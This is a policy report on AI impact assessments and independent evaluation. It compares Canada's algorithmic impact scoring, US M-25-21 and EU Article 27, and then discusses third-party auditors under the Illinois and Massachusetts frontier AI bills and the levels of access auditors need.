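| Revision | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes | On a schedule, and after significant modifications | When the deployer considers an element out of date |
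| Publication | Final results, in English and French | Not the assessment itself | No duty in the article |

The most surprising gap is in the test-results row. US agencies must test high-impact AI, but the seven headings do not include the results, so an agency could describe the expected benefit in general terms and leave the error rates in another file. Anyone using one of these templates should attach the test report anyway.

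US agencies must publish their AI inventories and waiver summaries, but they do not have to publish their assessments. They must put the in-house reviewer's comments in the file and give them to the person who accepts the risk, who can overrule the comments but cannot later claim not to have known about them.

#### Who is covered in the EU

Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It excludes systems that run critical infrastructure. A public hospital that uses AI to rank applicants for nursing jobs therefore has to write an assessment, while a private employer that uses the same high-risk system is usually exempt.

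The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one from the system's developer. This saves work, but a developer cannot know how a particular hospital's recruiters will treat a low score. The mitigation element covers only what the deployer will do once a risk has materialised, so a deployer could satisfy it with a complaints procedure and no plan for prevention.

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers may cross-refer to the relevant parts of the assessment required by data protection law, or copy them into this one. Previously, this assessment had to complement the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. Reusing material is sensible for describing what personal data a system uses. It is riskier for describing harms, because a system can protect personal data perfectly and still wrongly refuse people.

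Deployers do not yet have the final template. The European Commission is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed version to the national authority. The AI Act's article on the assessment does not require them to publish it, although the Act, as adopted in 2024, separately required public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database.

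An assessment can cover the six elements in a page or at book length. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments, runs to 64 pages. It includes a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the system uses, which would fill one of the gaps in Article 27. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public bodies through the assessment in five phases.

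### How Canada scores an assessment

Canada's risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The total is the raw score. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these, it takes 15 per cent off the raw score:

current score = 0.85 × raw score

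Otherwise the current score equals the raw score. The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I is up to 25 per cent, level II is 26 to 50, level III is 51 to 75, and level IV is 76 or above.

Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points. Here are three versions of the same hypothetical system:

| | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Level |
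|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just short of the deduction | 93 (55%) | 61 | 93 (55%) | III |
| One more mitigation point | 93 (55%) | 62 | 79 (47%) | II |
| Nine risk points missing because of "unknown" answers | 84 (49.7%) | 61 | 84 (49.7%) | II |

A department gets the full deduction if it has at least 62 mitigation points, and no deduction otherwise. The deduction lowers systems with a raw score of 87 to 99 from level III to level II, and those with a raw score of 129 to 149 from level IV to level III.

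Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could score zero for it and still qualify for the deduction with the other 67, though the directive would still require it to consult its lawyers.

The third row is more worrying because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about it.

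#### What changes with the level

The level determines the department's duties. These are the main differences between levels II and III in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended:

| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must decide |
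| Public information | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus how the system works, its training data and the results of any reviews or audits |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and completed courses |
| Approval | None | The department's deputy head |

Peer review starts at level II, with at least one expert. Level IV needs at least two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

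In the example, one mitigation point removes the requirement for a person to make the final decision. It would be safer to let mitigation reduce the paperwork but keep the human decision, because data checks, audit trails and appeals mostly help after a wrong decision, and a human decision-maker might prevent one. The argument for removing the requirement is that a department with good safeguards of this kind has reduced the risk and deserves lighter duties.

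#### Self-scoring

The department that wants the system also answers the assessment questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site, departments can use the questionnaire as often as they need. This lets a team that is still designing a system see early which choices add risk, but it also lets a team that has finished designing see which answers would result in a lower impact level.

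Peer review is the main check, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it for levels II to IV. Under the 2025 edition, reviewers check the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. However, the department chooses the reviewers, and level I has no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores itself at level I avoids the review that might have caught the error.

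Another problem with adding all the scores together is that severe effects on people cannot produce a high level by themselves. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points, or 31 per cent, from that area. That would put it at level II if it scored zero in the other areas, though no real system would. Data questions also carry slightly more weight than questions about effects on people.

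*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right, without numerical scores or averages. A grave threat to one right therefore stays visible however well the system does on the others. However, the ratings do not combine into an overall level that could trigger fixed duties, so somebody has to judge whether the worst one is acceptable. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers advice for the same researchers, but it is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations for deployers.

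### Published assessments

Canada has the best public collection of assessments, though it began slowly. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* now includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the tool that recognised proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN border app.

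Readers cannot tell how many departments comply from the number of assessments on the portal, because they would also need a list of every system that should have one. Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the questionnaire has changed. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the current one has 65 and 41.

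The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance work gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put the model at level I. At that level, the department did not need a peer review or have to notify claimants. One of the listed safeguards is that officers will recalculate a claim if the client inquires, but claimants who don't know about the model have less reason to inquire. The 20-page document doesn't prove that anyone lost money, but an advocate could use it to ask how this safeguard protects claimants who don't know about the model.

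The World Privacy Forum (2024) studied Canada's algorithmic impact assessment tool and interviewed two of the officials who oversee it. They called the tool a work in progress. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's repost of the study describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads published assessments to understand the systems that affect clients' cases.

Evidence that an assessment has stopped or changed a system is hard to find, partly because Canadian departments are required to publish only the final results, for systems about to go into use. If a department abandons a project because of a bad first score, the public may never find out. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, so publishing both versions would at least show what changed in between. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses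 around the April 2026 deadline, but it may have had reasons other than the assessments.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. After that review, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to publish the assessment before launch and extended the directive to hiring. In November 2024, officials proposed more changes in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, including a log of complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system. The log would let a reviewer compare the predicted harms with what happened.

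### Paperwork or a record

An official who has already paid for a system has an incentive to describe its risks as small. The US Department of Justice's entries of "None" under key risks show that an agency can complete a form with little effort. Research Money reported criticism of the Canadian tool on the grounds that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate anything and that the score is open to interpretation.

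Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, told Parliament that people implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Without a standard, there is no basis for failing a department that completes every field.

Defenders reply that even a self-serving assessment commits the owner to a position. The agency might write that caseworkers will clear most honest claims before payment stops, and that it expects to suspend no more than 70 honest claimants per 10,000 claims. If the figure turns out to be 300, an inspector or a court can ask who made the estimate, what they based it on, and why nobody stopped the system. If the agency had written nothing, it could say that nobody had foreseen the problem.

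This reply is persuasive for an assessment that contains numbers, but not for one that describes the risk of error as "low" and the mitigation as "human oversight", because no later event could contradict either description. The reply also depends on someone outside the owner's office being able to read the assessment, which Canada provides for and M-25-21 does not. A reviewer with little time should look first for statements that could turn out to be false, because an assessment without any is just paperwork.

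### Fields that depend on the vendor

A deployer can describe its own purpose, staff, appeals and costs. If the vendor has not supplied an algorithm description, though, the deployer cannot truthfully complete the entries on:

- what outcome the system predicts, such as proven fraud or a caseworker's past suspicion of it
- which inputs it uses, and whether any of them stands in for sex, ethnicity or disability
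- whose records trained it, and from which years and places
- whether it keeps learning in use, or the vendor changes it remotely
- why it flagged a particular person, which the agency must know to explain a decision.

In the Canadian questionnaire, these topics fall mainly under the algorithm and the data, which together account for 70 of the 169 risk points. In M-25-21, they fall under data and model capability, where the agency must summarise the data used in design, development and training. Under Article 27, a deployer must identify specific risks using the developer's information, so an omission by the developer carries over into the deployer's assessment.

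Testing fills only some of these gaps. An agency can change one input at a time and find that a claimant's postcode affects the score, but this won't reveal that the training records came from a single city, or that investigators there had checked some districts twice as often as others. M-25-21 makes allowance for agencies that lack access when they test a system, but not when they summarize its training data.

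The deployer should write "unknown" in these fields, with the date it asked the vendor and the reply it received. Copying from the sales brochure is worse than leaving the field empty, because the next reader will assume the deployer checked the claim. A Canadian department can also calculate its score twice, once with the lowest-scoring option for every unknown answer, as the instructions require, and once with the highest. If both totals give the same level, the missing information does not affect the department's duties. If the levels differ, as with scores of 84 and 93, the department should get the answers from the vendor before it lets the system decide anything without a person.

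## Who carries out an independent evaluation

Someone outside the project may be able to answer questions that a deployer has to mark "unknown" in an impact assessment. How much an outside evaluator finds depends a good deal on who they are.

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, sets its fee, picks the questions and decides whether to publish. Few evaluators are free of control by the organisation being evaluated in all four respects. A university laboratory that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

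### Five kinds of evaluator

| | Independence | Skill | Access | Who pays | Legal power | Best question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the organisation | Low | Knows the system well | Usually the most | The organisation | None | What should we fix before launch? |
| Auditor the organisation pays | Moderate | Strong on records, varies on AI | Whatever the contract or statute gives | The organisation | None | Did the organisation follow a stated rule? |
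| Government body | High, unless it is checking its own government | Uneven, but may have classified knowledge | By agreement or by law | Taxpayers | Strong if a statute grants it | Did anyone break the law, or endanger national security? |
| Accredited private verifier | Moderate, with a licence to lose | At least the licensing minimum | Set by the scheme | Usually the developer | Set by the scheme | How do several companies compare with one standard? |
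| Outside researchers and journalists | High | Often deep but narrow | Often only the public product | Grants, universities, newsrooms | None, and some legal risk | What has nobody inside asked? |

M-25-21 lets a federal agency have one of its employees review an impact assessment. For the fraud detector, a statistician from another division could rerun the tests within days and ask the caseworkers about odd results. This takes little enough work to repeat for every new version. But the review protects claimants poorly if the statistician's own director bought the detector. The reviewer should report to someone who gains nothing from the launch, such as an inspector general, and should be able to file objections that the director cannot edit.

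A paid auditor is most dependable when a second auditor with the same data would have to reach the same answer. New York City's yearly bias audit of hiring tools mostly meets this condition because it consists of selection rates and impact ratios. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. Those rules work well enough for calculating ratios, but deciding whether the employer can justify a ratio takes judgement, and an auditor who wants next year's contract can make a series of lenient choices that are each defensible. An employer that wants a credible audit should agree a fixed fee, give up the right to dismiss the auditor over the findings, let the auditor publish, and disclose any other work the firm does for it.

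Government bodies can have powers that no private evaluator has, but often they don't. CAISI, for example, relies on voluntary agreements. Political priorities can also keep a subject such as bias out of a government's tests.

Outside evaluators do best when they already have the data they need. Wong and colleagues could test Epic's sepsis model because their university's hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records. A journalist investigating the applicant ranker would not have its scores for real applicants or those applicants' records. The journalist could submit pairs of invented résumés to show that the word "women's" lowers a score, but could not show how many real applicants lost an interview because of it.

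### The Illinois audit

Illinois has the most detailed American rules on who may audit a frontier developer. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California had dropped a similar audit requirement from its own bill. The Illinois statute is the only law in the country that requires a third-party audit for frontier models. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, calls it the only AI law in the country with such a requirement, but New York City also requires an independent auditor for its bias audit.

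The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The enacted audit provisions are the same as those in the engrossed bill, the version that the first chamber passed.

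The Act takes effect in 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to write and follow a safety framework do not apply until 2028. Several summaries describe only the audit as the main delayed part. The duties to publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use and avoid misleading statements apply from 2027. An auditor hired in the first week of 2028 could check a year of compliance with those duties, but would have almost no record of whether the developer followed its Illinois framework. The auditor could, however, look at the framework the company already publishes under California's law.

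#### Money

The Act prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment or its amount depend on the audit's results, for example by paying more for a favorable report than for a critical one.

The Act does not define "financial interest". Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year for auditing a developer and $4 million for advising it on security. If the term covers only things like shares and loans, the firm may do both jobs. If it covers any stake in the client's goodwill, the advisory contract disqualifies the firm. The broader reading is hard to limit, because the audit fee also gives the firm such a stake, and the Act expressly allows the fee.

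The developer also chooses the auditor. The Act doesn't limit how many years the same firm can serve or make the firm's staff wait before taking a job with the developer. Its ban on result-dependent pay doesn't clearly stop a developer from replacing the auditor after an unfavorable report. Auditors know this, so the risk of being replaced puts pressure on them even if the developer never mentions it.

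#### Competence and contents

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The state doesn't license or approve auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

The auditor's report must contain:

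- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the firm manages such conflicts
- the method, and the nature of the information reviewed
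- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls is probably the most useful item. If a framework lets a safety officer delay a release, an auditor can ask when the officer last did so and what happened next. Naming the auditors and their method also lets readers judge the work. An audit by two lawyers who read policies for a week deserves less weight than one by a team that included biologists and examined the original test records. The Act lets the auditor see the materials reasonably necessary for the job, under the developer's security rules, and requires the developer to publish a redacted report.

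### Compliance and safety are different questions

The Act requires an audit of the developer, although the title of DLA Piper's guide describes the Act as requiring "third-party audits of AI models". The auditor checks whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it, reviewed it every year, published its transparency reports and sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use. The statute's list of contents does not require the auditor to test a model or say how dangerous it is.

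Suppose a developer's framework requires it to add safeguards if a model scores above 70 per cent on a virology test. Its staff give the model one attempt at each question and no tools, and it scores 62 per cent. An auditor confirms that the staff ran the test, recorded the score and got the required signature, and reports substantial compliance. A safety evaluator would rerun the test with search tools and several attempts. If the model then scored 81 per cent, the developer would have misjudged the danger despite following every step of the framework.

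A company can also deviate from its framework without endangering anyone, for example by releasing a harmless model two days before a required signature.

An auditor could confirm that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the biology tests that company policy calls for and recorded its reasons for placing the model below the CB-2 threshold. It is harder to judge whether the model actually belongs below that threshold. This is a scientific question, and answering it requires people who can use the model as well as a skilled attacker would.

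Two provisions bring the Illinois auditor closer to that question. The first requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and each transparency report to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet both requirements while using very few outside evaluators. The second, stronger provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because this ban is in the section the audit covers, a careful auditor has to compare the company's public claims with its evidence. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would look for claims that the company's own test results contradict.

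A compliance audit is useful because, without one, a developer could publish a strict framework and quietly stop following it. But the audit report does not establish whether the model is safe.

### Massachusetts would require both

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered in July, would make the audit and the evaluation separate duties. It would require an annual compliance audit, modelled closely on the Illinois one, and an independent evaluation of the developer's models for each category of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

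The evaluators would independently assess each risk, considering the model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards. They would also assess whether the models can automate AI research. They would then examine the developer's latest risk report and state whether they disagreed with any of its claims, including the overall level of risk. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and the right to ask relevant questions, and they would have to publish their own report. Several specialist firms could share the work if each made clear which part it had done.

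The independence rule is also stricter than in Illinois. An evaluator would have to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and certify this in writing to the attorney general before accepting the job. The certificate would list the evaluator's sources of funding and any recent work for the developer. The developer could still pay for the evaluation if no other funding existed. The amendment doesn't define how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client before the evaluator counts as financially dependent.

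*Economic Development Bill*, state senator Will Brownsberger's summary of the Senate package, lists the audits and the tests every four months. The House version includes neither. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still talking on 3 December. If they don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse when the session ends.

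The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology firms about the four-monthly evaluations. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the proposal would cause confusion. Part of that worry is reasonable, since Massachusetts would become the fourth state with its own frontier law, after California, New York and Illinois, and definitions and dates could differ slightly between them. However, this is a stronger reason to adopt one national rule than to have no outside evaluation.

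### Licensed verification organisations

A national rule exists only as a discussion draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large frontier developers would hire to perform audits. Licensing could solve a problem that Illinois leaves open, because the government would judge auditors' competence before developers hired them and could put them out of business for signing off bad work.

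Developers would still choose and pay the verifier, so a licence only partly removes the conflict of interest. If one verifier was known to be lenient, developers could all go to it. The regulator would need to repeat a sample of each verifier's work to detect leniency.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Depending on its wording and timing, the override could block the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. The Illinois Act already lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if the state has recognised that rule and it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

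DLA Piper notes that a new Virginia law, SB 384, directs state officials to study whether a system of verification organisations is feasible and what effect it would have.

### European self-assessment and outside evaluators

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale. Developers perform this assessment themselves for most listed uses, including recruitment and public benefits. The developer checks its own quality-management system and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. An outside organisation, called a notified body, is required mainly when developers of some biometric systems have not fully applied the official standards, or when product law already requires one, as it does for many medical devices.

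The applicant ranker could therefore go on sale in Germany with a CE mark but no outside test. Legislators allowed this because notified bodies were scarce and national authorities can inspect a product after it goes on sale. But a German employer who sees the mark should ask the developer who tested the ranker and whose applications they used.

The EU asks for more outside scrutiny of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can voluntarily sign its 2025 code of practice to show how they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty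 in their risk assessment. This second exception reflects how small the profession is. It also gives developers little reason to offer evaluators generous fees or access, since unattractive terms make a failed search more likely.

### New York's plan to test models itself

New York is building its own testing centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Spangler (2026) reported on 10 November, in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, that the centre would independently test frontier systems, do research and train specialists. *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026) adds that its researchers will examine whether systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

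According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), the centre has two interim directors, from Cornell Tech and Columbia University, and more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions around the state. Its initial funding is $30 million from donors led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state university system. Researchers can also use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project.

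Developers are not the centre's clients, so they cannot pressure it by threatening to take their business elsewhere. Its scientists should still disclose any grants or consulting fees from developers. The larger uncertainty is whether the centre can get access to models before release. Without a developer's cooperation or a legal right to test unreleased models, it can test only what the public can already use, so it will find any dangers after release.

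#### What the RAISE Act requires

Governor Hochul's office also hopes that the centre's researchers will scrutinise the safety frameworks that companies produce under New York's RAISE Act, according to a Politico report in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The Act, the state's counterpart to California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Politico described companies as submitting their frameworks, but the Binghamton report said that large developers must publish them, which DLA Piper's comparison of the three state laws supports. Frontier developers must also publish information about their models and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must register with the state.

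None of this is an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California law. A developer can therefore comply with the RAISE Act without hiring an outside evaluator, and the state will depend on its own staff, who are still few, to read the frameworks critically. The new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The centre's 80 scientists could fill much of the gap if they can spare time from their research.

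### Few evaluators and no settled standard

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says Illinois's late start gives people who work on AI safety about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. If ten companies qualified as large frontier developers, Illinois would need ten audits a year. The Massachusetts amendment would add at least 30 evaluations, each covering every category of catastrophic risk. Developers compete with evaluators for specialists and can usually pay more.

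The amendment addresses the shortage of evaluators by requiring the attorney general to support new evaluation organisations. Dividing the work among specialists also helps, because a small group that knows only biology can then take part. Accreditation may make the shortage worse at first. If a licence requires years of experience in a field that barely existed three years ago, only large consulting firms with well-organised paperwork will get one. It would be better to start by giving small groups provisional licences and having a government scientist repeat some of their tests.

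The lack of standards is harder to fix. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, supports outside assessment as a way to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also warns that evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Financial auditors have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but nobody has written comparable rules for deciding when a model gives significant help with a weapon.

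A compliance audit avoids this problem by using the developer's own framework as the standard. This makes audits possible now, but an auditor will find it hard to fail a company whose framework is vague. If a company promises only that "we test for biological risks before release", the auditor has little to check. If it promises that "four virologists spend 80 hours with a version that has no safeguards", the auditor can check the number of virologists, their hours and the version they used, so the more careful company runs a greater risk of a bad report. Regulators could correct this by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, and auditors could help by reporting which promises were too vague to check.

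### Auditors who depend on their clients

The best evidence about paid auditors comes from pollution control. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had always chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

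The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It is also easier to remeasure emissions than to recheck a judgement about a model. Still, the old Gujarat arrangement resembles the Illinois one in the most important respects, because in both the client chose and paid the auditor. The ban on result-dependent fees is useful, but it does not remove the auditor's stronger incentive to please the client, which is the prospect of another contract.

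Having the state assign auditors would remove more of that incentive. The state could collect a fee from each developer and choose an evaluator from an approved list, after checking for conflicts of interest and relevant skills. Developers could fairly object to giving a firm they had not chosen access to their most valuable secrets. Letting them reject one or two names would meet most of that objection while leaving the choice with the state. The Massachusetts amendment requires the attorney general to arrange government or pooled funding if legislators provide the money, but the developer still picks the evaluator.

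The amendment would also allow the attorney general to publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding real problems and on feedback from developers. The attorney general should use that feedback carefully. A developer can legitimately complain that an evaluator misunderstood its system, but a rating that rises with client satisfaction would reward evaluators for being lenient.

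### Safe harbours

Some supporters of private verification want a certificate to protect the developer in court. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. Such protection gives companies a reason to accept voluntary verification, which could build the verification profession faster than a mandate would.

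Legal protection for certified developers also means that if the verifier misses a fault, an injured person may lose a case that would otherwise have succeeded. It would give developers a strong reason to look for the verifier most likely to certify them. A narrower protection would be safer, such as a presumption of reasonable care that a court drops if the developer withheld evidence or changed the model after certification.

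The Illinois Act states that its duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so a good audit report is at most evidence in the developer's favour.

### Researchers whom nobody hired

Outside researchers are still needed when audits are mandatory, because they can ask questions that neither the developer nor the legislature thought of. Their work often looks like misuse. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a weapon has to send it dangerous requests, and the developer may close the account or threaten to sue for breaching its terms of use.

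The Illinois whistleblower rules protect a developer's own safety staff and don't mention outside researchers. Signatories to the EU code, however, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test models within certain limits, such as leaving confidential user data alone and following a responsible disclosure policy. Only the companies that signed have made this promise, and it doesn't protect a researcher testing the applicant ranker.

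A statute could give similar protection to researchers who test decision systems in good faith. It would need to define good faith precisely enough that a thief could not claim it. To test the résumé ranker, a researcher might have to use invented applicants, submit no more pairs of résumés than the test needs, withdraw them before they displace real candidates, and tell the employer about any serious fault before publishing. The employer could still dispute the findings but could not sue the researcher for running the test.

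## What evaluators can find with each kind of access

Pairs of invented résumés can show that an applicant ranker penalises the word "women's", but not why it does so, whether it penalises other words, or whether a fairer ranker would pick good staff equally well. Evaluators need more access to answer those questions, and that access exposes the developer to more risk.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives full use of the model, including its weights and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model: source code, documentation, training data and the developer's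 own test results.

The table divides access into seven levels, but a higher level does not always include the ones below it. An evaluator can have the training data without the model, or the weights without any documents.

| Access | What an evaluator can newly find out about the ranker | What stays hidden | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The impact ratio, and whether one word moves an applicant on or off the shortlist | The cause of a gap, near misses, and words nobody tried | Low: staff time, and imitation by someone who collects many answers |
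| Output probabilities or scores | How many points a word costs, even if the applicant stays on the shortlist | Words nobody tried, and the origin of the penalty | Scores can reveal how the model works |
| Algorithm description and documentation | What the ranker predicts, such as past hiring decisions, and from which inputs | Whether the description is accurate, and what the ranker learned | Competitors may copy the method, and applicants may game it |
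| Training and test data | Whether most of the records are men's, and whether test applicants also appear in the training data | Which patterns in the data the ranker learned | Leaks of applicants' personal data and of the developer's methods for preparing data |
| Source code | How the program turns a résumé into inputs, what training rewards, and whether a hand-written rule overrides the score | The weights, including the −0.8 for "women's" | Loss of trade secrets, and exposure of security flaws |
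| Model weights | Every penalty, including those for words nobody tried | Why training produced the penalty and, in a large model, what most weights mean | Theft of the whole model |
| Ability to retrain | Whether a ranker without the penalty would choose staff as well | The developer's motives, and what recruiters do with the list | Misuse of altered copies, and the cost of computing |

### What each level adds

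Access to outputs can mean records of past decisions or new queries. Records show how real applicants fared. With queries, the evaluator can change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see how the output changes. New York City's bias audits normally use records, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors may use test data, such as invented applicants, only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

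Tests with invented applicants can mislead when those applicants differ from the real ones. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper proposing that platforms and auditors cooperate, shows that a black-box auditor who doesn't know the platform's real population gets a biased estimate. If every invented woman mentions a women's team but only one real woman in ten does, the test will greatly exaggerate the gap between women and men. Many evaluators have to work with invented applicants or a sample of past decisions. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for audits, found that black-box access was the most common kind in audits of public-sector algorithms.

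Evaluators who see scores can find effects that a shortlist hides. Suppose the ranker, which adds 0.4 points for each year of experience and subtracts 0.8 for the word "women's", shortlists anyone who scores at least 1.0. The word then changes the result only for applicants with at least 2.5 but less than 4.5 years' experience. If an evaluator tests one pair of applicants with five years' experience and another with two, each pair differing only in the word, both applicants in the first pair will be shortlisted and both in the second rejected. The shortlist will therefore show no penalty, but the scores will show a loss of 0.8 in each pair.

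If the ranker is a weighted sum of twenty known inputs, an evaluator who can change each input separately can recover every weight with 21 queries, one as a baseline and one for each input. A competitor with the same access could do the same. With larger models, output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

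The evaluator can use a description of the algorithm to decide which inputs to vary. The description also shows whether the model was trained to predict the wrong target, such as past hiring decisions instead of job performance, which queries alone can't prove. With the training data, the evaluator can explain a penalty against some applicants after finding it, but can't predict it. For example, if most of the rejected women in the old records also had a career gap, one training run might produce a model that penalizes the word "women's" and another might produce one that penalizes the gap. Cen and Alur use the term "model multiplicity" for this problem, in which the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

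Source code shows the objective the developer set for training. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who had read the code might have questioned the weighting earlier. Cen and Alur also write that the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable intellectual property, which explains why developers guard it so closely.

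#### Looking for a fairer alternative

Retraining matters most in discrimination cases, where the person suing may have to prove that an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative exists. The obvious way to prove this is to build one, but few claimants can afford to train a large model, and developers often refuse to share their own models.

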